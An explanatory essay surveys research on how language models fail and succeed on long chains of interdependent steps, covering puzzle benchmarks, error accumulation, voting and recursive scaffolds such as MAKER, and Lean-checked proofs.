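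Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that length could not be the problem, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 moves. It had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

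The 100-pair puzzle has a much longer solution than the five-pair puzzle but requires far less planning, so it is a good example of length without much interdependence. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time without separating anyone from their agent, and the same trip works for any number of pairs. With five pairs and a boat for three, most choices of passengers eventually lead to a forbidden combination.

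### Which collapses have moved

Results on River Crossing improved within months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs and a boat for two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two. In Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, two rows of checkers have to change places. The 2025 models had trouble with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. *LEAD* (2026) reports that o4-mini, helped by a program that divided up the task, solved it with 13 on each side, which takes 195 moves.

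Published results on the Tower of Hanoi have changed less. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on it and eight other puzzles, and again argued for a complexity limit. A limit on the Tower of Hanoi is not surprising, because each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also offers a simpler explanation for the failures, which is that small random errors accumulate. Models had to follow an algorithm in the prompt to list the first moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks and shuffled labels, and their accuracy fell along the curve that such errors would produce. This makes a breakdown in reasoning a less likely cause, but a constant error rate per move can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves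 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so the error rate may depend on the size of the puzzle.

Looking ahead seems to be harder for models than following a known procedure. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), models had to find a path through a network in which a wrong branch could continue for several links before ending. The accuracy of R1, o3-mini and o3 dropped abruptly toward zero as they had to look further ahead, and it dropped sooner when there were more branches. The models wrote fewer tokens on the harder problems, so they weren't running out of tokens and a higher limit wouldn't have helped.

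Models from late 2026 still do worse as chains of dependent steps grow longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to set off the next. These scenes are closer to an interdependent picture than a logic puzzle is, because a misplaced object can stop every later event. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score with few steps. Its score fell much less when it worked through a coding tool.

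### A model's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from carrying out a plan by using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. The model then receives one word at a time, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The chain is long, but each step depends on earlier steps only through the running total.

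Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the smaller models, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps correctly. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, and the benefit did not appear to shrink as size increased, though no model family had more than four sizes to compare. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the pⁿ formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks.

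The models' accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes, so they edited the record of earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. With a completely correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect at step 100, but their accuracy fell as the record contained more wrong answers. Making the models larger had fixed the trouble with long text, but it did not stop earlier mistakes from leading to new ones.

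Reasoning before each answer did fix this problem in Qwen3 models, which performed equally well at step 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or that the models were working out each step afresh. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals did not fully solve the problem, because they also made mistakes while rechecking. In a long picture prompt, a model that doesn't reason first might put the fox in the wrong place and then be more likely to make a mistake with the raven.

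Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, neither Qwen3 32B nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could add more than six. Kimi K2 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so the two models differ less in computation than in size. DeepSeek-V3 could not add four words, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, added more than 100.

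Among the leading reasoning models of August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up values for 120 words with 80% success, Grok 4 for 384, Claude 4 Sonnet for 432 and GPT-5 for 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. At that rate, it could usually handle a thousand requirements arranged in a simple chain. Addition has an unusually simple structure, though, and a scene in which any object can affect any other would be harder.

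*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (September 2026) reports a stricter test, in which a model successfully carried out MD5 through 196 dependent tool calls. MD5 scrambles data so thoroughly that a single wrong bit spoils the result. Repeated votes on the arithmetic helped the model, but its success is still evidence that errors in a long chain don't have to add up to failure.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

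Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. On the easiest Apple puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to bring out this kind of failure. Some models became less accurate on them the longer they reasoned. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends on the task.

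Newer models show similar patterns, but the results are harder to interpret. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the best explanation for a set of facts. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly, 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps, and 33.3% when it wrote eight. The researchers did not assign the number of steps at random. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so the drop at eight steps doesn't show that the extra steps caused the errors.

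A tight limit on answer length can falsely suggest the same effect. With at most 4,096 tokens per answer, the version of Qwen3 30B trained for long reasoning solved 35.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, while the version trained to follow instructions solved 70.9%. The reasoning version solved 92% of the small puzzles and none of the large ones, as one would expect if it often ran out of tokens before answering. Skaisgiris and colleagues instead suspect that extended reasoning distracted the model.

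### What ten times the budget buys

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) gives a pessimistic account of how much computation better scores require. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's scores on a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Each tenfold increase in computation per answer raised the score by about the same number of points. Forethought points out that computer scientists usually regard needing exponentially more computation for steady gains as a sign of brute force.

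Repeated attempts have similarly diminishing returns. When Zhou and colleagues gave two small models more attempts at each arithmetic problem, every doubling of the number of attempts added about the same amount to the score. Each tenfold increase in attempts raised the difficulty of the problems the models could solve by a fixed amount.

But a fixed gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks the leading models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. According to Forethought, the computation used for training grew fourfold a year, or about 2.2 times in seven months. Task length therefore grew nearly in proportion to training computation. Better methods also contributed, so developers couldn't expect the same gain from computation alone.

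For a single line of reasoning, the answer depends on how we measure difficulty. On grid puzzles, o1-preview's token use rose in proportion to the number of conflicts, up to about 20. It solved about the same share of extra-large puzzles as GPT-4o did of medium ones, using roughly ten times as many tokens on average. The extra-large puzzles have at least 10,000 times as many possible grids as the medium ones, but only about twice as many cells. In the Tower of Hanoi, ten times as many moves are enough for only three more disks.

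The favorable rate cannot continue for every puzzle, either. Zebra puzzles in general are NP-complete, and Lin and colleagues note that the reasoning a fixed-size model needs may grow exponentially with grid size.

The computation needed for the imagined picture varies over the same range. If a model can place each object once, after checking it against all the objects already there, the work grows with the number of pairs, and ten times the computation allows about three times as many objects. If each object has three possible positions and the model has to try every combination, each new object triples the work, and ten times the computation allows only two more objects. The computation a longer prompt needs therefore depends mostly on how often a later sentence makes the model undo an earlier choice.

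## Dividing the work, checking it and storing it outside the model

A model that draws as it reads often has to undo earlier choices when it reaches later sentences. A scaffold, the program code around a model, can prevent much of this by having the model read the whole prompt and plan the scene before drawing. The scaffold divides the computation for each answer among many small calls to the model, each with a narrow task.

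### The ten-thousand-word prompt, step by step

Nobody seems to have tested a scaffold on a prompt like the reader's, but one could work like this:

1. The program saves the prompt in a file and numbers its sentences.
2. The model reads the file a page at a time and writes each requirement as a row in a table, with the objects it mentions.
3. The program groups the rows that share an object. The fox's group now contains his newspaper and both birds, although the sentences about them are 9,000 words apart.
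4. The model plans the scene as labeled boxes, starting with the largest objects, and the program tests whether any boxes collide.
5. The model draws the picture one region at a time.
6. A fresh call to the model checks each row against the picture.
7. The model repairs whatever failed, and the program sends the repaired row and its whole group back for checking.

The grouping saves a lot of computation. Checking every pair of a thousand requirements separately would take 499,500 calls, but if each requirement interacts with about ten others, the groups contain only about 5,000 pairs.

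The table of requirements is the weakest part. If the model leaves the parrot out of the table, every later check passes even though the picture is wrong. The model may also fail to identify "the bird from the piano" as the parrot, and then the program puts it in the wrong group. Comparing the table with the prompt sentence by sentence would catch some of these mistakes.

### Recursive language models

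*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a general scaffold of this type. It stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session, where the main model can run code. The main model starts with only a description of the prompt, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The code can make these calls in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of them. The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a short extract of what the code prints.

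They tested the design on OOLONG, a benchmark from *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). In its synthetic half, the prompt is a long list of short texts, and the model might have to find the most common category or how the mix changed after a certain date. Each text is easy to classify, but nearly every line affects the answer. Most models scored below 50% on the benchmark at 128,000 tokens. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category beside each text, four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding and counting the right items. A program does this well once it has the categories.

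Zhang and colleagues also made a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer is a list of pairs of entries and depends on nearly every possible pair. The costs below are averages per task. The recursive systems use GPT-5 as the main model, which calls the cheaper GPT-5 mini.

| System | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Cost | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
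| Claude Code, with the prompt in a file | 48.0 | $0.98 | 6.5 | $2.99 |
| Recursive, but with no calls to other models | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

The improvement on pairs is very large, but it comes from only 20 questions. It is also weaker evidence about handling conflicting requirements than the task's name suggests. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, calls to the model classified the entries line by line. Code can then go through the pairs. Each entry's category is independent of the others, whereas the fox's newspaper may have to move because of the parrot.

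For the imagined prompt of 10,000 words, the main benefit of a scaffold is probably that it divides and checks the work, not that it keeps the text outside the model. The recursive system beat GPT-5 consistently only above 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,600 words. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that recursive systems often did worse than the plain model on texts under 131,000 tokens.

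More levels of calls don't always help, either. On OOLONG, the model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level and 32.0 with three, partly because it often made coding mistakes and each further level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiments with two other models and found that a second level lowered accuracy. In one example, the time needed rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

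The other half of OOLONG is closer to an interdependent prompt. It uses transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells that fans had counted by hand. The players may return to an event much later or change it after the fact, so it's hard to cut a transcript into pieces that make sense alone. Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a simple agent that could search the transcript and run code. The agent scored 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading directly when there was one transcript, and 18 points lower when there were two.

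Newer scaffolds do better on these transcripts. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on transcripts of about 175,000 tokens. The model scored 20.7 alone and 33.3 in the recursive scaffold. Training it to use the scaffold raised the score to as much as 49.5, about half the available points.

### A million moves without a mistake

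*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task as finely as possible, making a fresh model call for every step. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone had succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call.

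For each move, the program calls the model repeatedly and counts each answer as a vote, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of confusion. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly once in a thousand for short responses.

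If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the chance of getting all s moves right with a required lead of k votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Each extra vote required allows tasks about a thousand times longer, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

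MAKER made every move correctly. It used many votes from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning, and needed more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars on this task compared with the other commercial models they considered.

But the researchers had already done the hardest part of the planning. They decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt, so the experiment tests how reliably a system can carry out a plan. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because the current position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs from earlier steps. In early trials of a more general version, the system worked out for itself how to break the multiplication of large numbers into smaller tasks. Meyerson and colleagues call those results promising and say it is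 an open question which important problems can be divided this way.

### What voting can fix

In 1956, John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that a machine built from unreliable parts can work reliably if it has enough copies of each part and takes a vote among them. This works even if the parts that count the votes sometimes fail too, as long as all failures are rare and independent.

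Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 requirements wrong 1% of the time. The program asks three times about each one and takes the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The chance of meeting all 1,000 requirements rises from 0.004% to 74%. With five answers it would be 99%.

Now suppose half the errors are shared. For each requirement, there is a 0.5% chance that every answer contains the same mistake, perhaps because its wording is easy to misread. Each answer also has a 0.5% chance of a mistake of its own on each requirement.

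| Answers per requirement | All 1,000 right, independent errors | All 1,000 right, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% |

More votes can't raise the last column above 0.7%, because voting removes only the mistakes that the answers don't share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes voting in nearly the same way, with a hidden event that makes all the voters less reliable at once.

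In practice, models share errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how prediction markets should be settled. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. The actual gain was smaller because the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Letting the models discuss their answers made the results worse.

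MAKER largely avoided this problem. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never made an error on the same move both times. In the full run, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the filter for long and badly formatted responses removed some shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes. For the picture, one check could be whether the parrot is on the fox's shoulder, and another could be which birds are there.

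A checker that never approves a wrong answer is much better than a vote. If it also accepts every right answer, the model can retry after each failure. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 1,000 requirements would take about 1,010 attempts, instead of 3,000 with voting, and no mistakes would remain. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the loop never finishes, but the program can identify which requirement is unmet. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of certification from MAKER's voting and from debates in which a model can be persuasive and wrong.

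### Why entangled work is harder to divide

Voting can even turn correct answers into one that contradicts the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that a fox has a ball, a newspaper and an umbrella and is holding exactly two of them. Three drafts each get this right. He holds the ball and the newspaper in the first, the ball and the umbrella in the second, and the newspaper and the umbrella in the third. He holds each object in two of the three drafts, so a separate majority vote on each object has him holding all three.

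Voting on whole drafts would rarely work, because two drafts would hardly ever agree. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, requiring each call to get m steps right multiplies the expected cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting one step right, if the required lead in votes stays the same. With a 1% error rate per step, that is a factor of 2.7 for groups of 100 steps and about 23,000 for all 1,000 at once. The best groups are therefore small and have few connections to each other, but some prompts can't be divided that way.

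Repairing one mistake can also introduce others. Suppose a first draft has 20 mistakes. If each repair breaks an average of 0.5 other requirements, the model will need about 40 repairs. If the average is 0.9, it will need about 200, and if the average is one or more, the number of mistakes won't tend to fall. Small changes in how tightly the requirements are connected can therefore determine whether checking and repairing works.

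Errors also spread when each step builds on the last. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied long runs of AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A scaffold that starts each call with a fresh context can leave out the earlier mistake, but if the mistake is in the stored plan, every later call receives it.

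The best test of a scaffold on interdependent problems so far is LongCoT-mini, which Zhang and colleagues used in their 2025 paper. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% in the recursive scaffold, and 65.6% in the scaffold when people added hints about how to divide each type of problem. Results varied widely by subject. Without hints, the scaffold raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%, but the mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% because the model divided the problems badly. Hints raised the mathematics score to 32.0%.

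### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are long, and their steps depend on each other, so one false step can invalidate everything after it. They also have the best checkers, such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) explains that the language relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check the proofs independently. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, later steps can use it without rechecking its proof, which makes a long proof much easier to divide than a crowded picture.

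The mathematics OpenAI released in 2026 is the largest test of such output. In August, the company released ten results with Lean proofs and said each had cost less than $2,000, though, as Willison (2026) noted, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

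These proofs show that AI systems can produce long chains of dependent steps without a mistake. Lean catches small slips, such as a wrong sign, that a human reader easily misses. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate could be higher, because readers may find more mistakes in the manuscripts that have no formal proof.

The proofs provide much less evidence about long prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A mathematics problem usually has a short statement and one main requirement, a proof. Only the answer is long, and the model can choose its own approach. The ten-thousand-word prompt leaves far less freedom because the user has already fixed a thousand details. The model also made publishable progress on only about 9% of the problems, but a person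 with one long prompt needs that particular prompt to work.

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what somebody meant to ask. The table of requirements in the picture scaffold has the same weakness. Somebody has to translate the request correctly before checking can help, and no program can check whether a picture satisfies "the fox looks pleased with himself" the way Lean checks a proof.

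People have sometimes done part of this work. For OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, an earlier set of mathematical results, staff set up an exchange between the model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

### Whether a scaffold is more scale

A defender of scale can argue that a scaffold adds nothing new. Files and loops are among the oldest tools in computing, and they contain no knowledge of the prompt's subject. All the understanding comes from the calls to the model, so a scaffold is a way to use more computation on one answer, much as people use paper to work through a problem.

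The results give this argument some support. Scaffolds help strong models more than weak ones, because a model has to be good enough to use its notes. On the eight benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026, the older Qwen3-30B's average fell from 22.6 alone to 15.3 in the recursive scaffold, while Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 30.5 to 46.1. In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues hoped that training models to work this way would become "a new axis of scale".

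A critic can reply that this is the symbolic machinery people like Marcus have long recommended. The scaffold puts the prompt in a variable, and exact rules determine what happens to it. The 2026 paper even calls such systems "neurosymbolic", the usual word for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. Bertsch and colleagues wrote that OOLONG captures "capabilities not yet addressed by scale alone", and Meyerson and colleagues presented MAKER as an alternative to building ever more intelligent models.

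The critic's best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the model and training examples the same. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One version of the model kept the complete record of its work in context, while the other started a new context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer.

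Both versions were nearly perfect on records as long as those in training. On records 2 to 2.5 times as long, the version with separate pages was right 98.6% of the time, while the version that saw everything was right 10.6% of the time, about the same as guessing a digit. Hiding information helped on this task. The version that saw the full record had learned shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to be the answer in its training examples.

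The best reply comes from the same paper, in which Yang and colleagues proved that an ordinary model with written reasoning can imitate the separate pages exactly, with a few more layers and a constant factor more parameters. This fits the earlier result that a transformer with unlimited reasoning steps can imitate Turing's clerk. The scaffold therefore doesn't make a new class of problems solvable for a model that can already write without limit, but it does make training more likely to find a rule that keeps working. The experiment used only one small model size, so a much larger model might avoid the shortcuts.

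Neither side is entirely right. If every scaffold counts as scale, so does anything that runs on a computer, and no result could contradict the scale-only account. People designed MAKER's fixed steps and voting rule, so scale alone doesn't explain its success. But a system that completes tasks with a file and a checker shows no difference in kind on those tasks. The million-constraint bet avoids this problem only by banning checkers.

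### Who plans the division

Who worked out the plan matters more. People supplied the steps and the strategy in MAKER, while in the recursive scaffold of 2025 they supplied the Python session and general instructions, and the model decided how to divide each problem. The scaffold's gains from human hints on LongCoT-mini roughly measure how much planning it could not yet do without help.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues moved more of the planning into training. They trained models in the scaffold on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The models often did nearly as well on the long versions, because each call still resembled those they had seen in training. Some of what the models learned also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model trained to sort questions into categories could use the same approach to classify spam.

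This worked when the new task could be divided in the same way as the old one. On eight harder benchmarks that needed other approaches, training on the short tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by only 2.4 points. A different method produced a gain of 12.4 points. The stronger model Claude Opus 5.5 studied public samples of each benchmark and worked out a program that could solve it, and the smaller model then trained on examples of such programs. After this training, it used further calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and finished in about a third as many turns. The smaller model could now plan the work itself, but it had learned from plans that Claude discovered on tasks chosen by people.

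A last experiment shows that advice and training can have opposite effects. The researchers chained four tasks together, so the model had to solve each one to receive the next. The trained model solved 97.5% of these tasks individually, which would give about 90% for four in a row if nothing else changed, but it completed only 55.2% of the chains. When the researchers suggested that it hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, the rate fell to 47.2%. After training on examples of doing this, it rose to 77.5%.

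Alexander expected planning and rechecking to come from hand-built additions, training or both, and so far they have come from both. A stricter test would give a trained system an unfamiliar type of interdependent prompt, without hints or samples, and see whether it finds a workable order for the choices. If larger models and more training keep improving results on that test, scale can supply planning once a model has somewhere to write. If people or stronger models always have to provide the plan, critics will have found an ability that the trained system still lacks.
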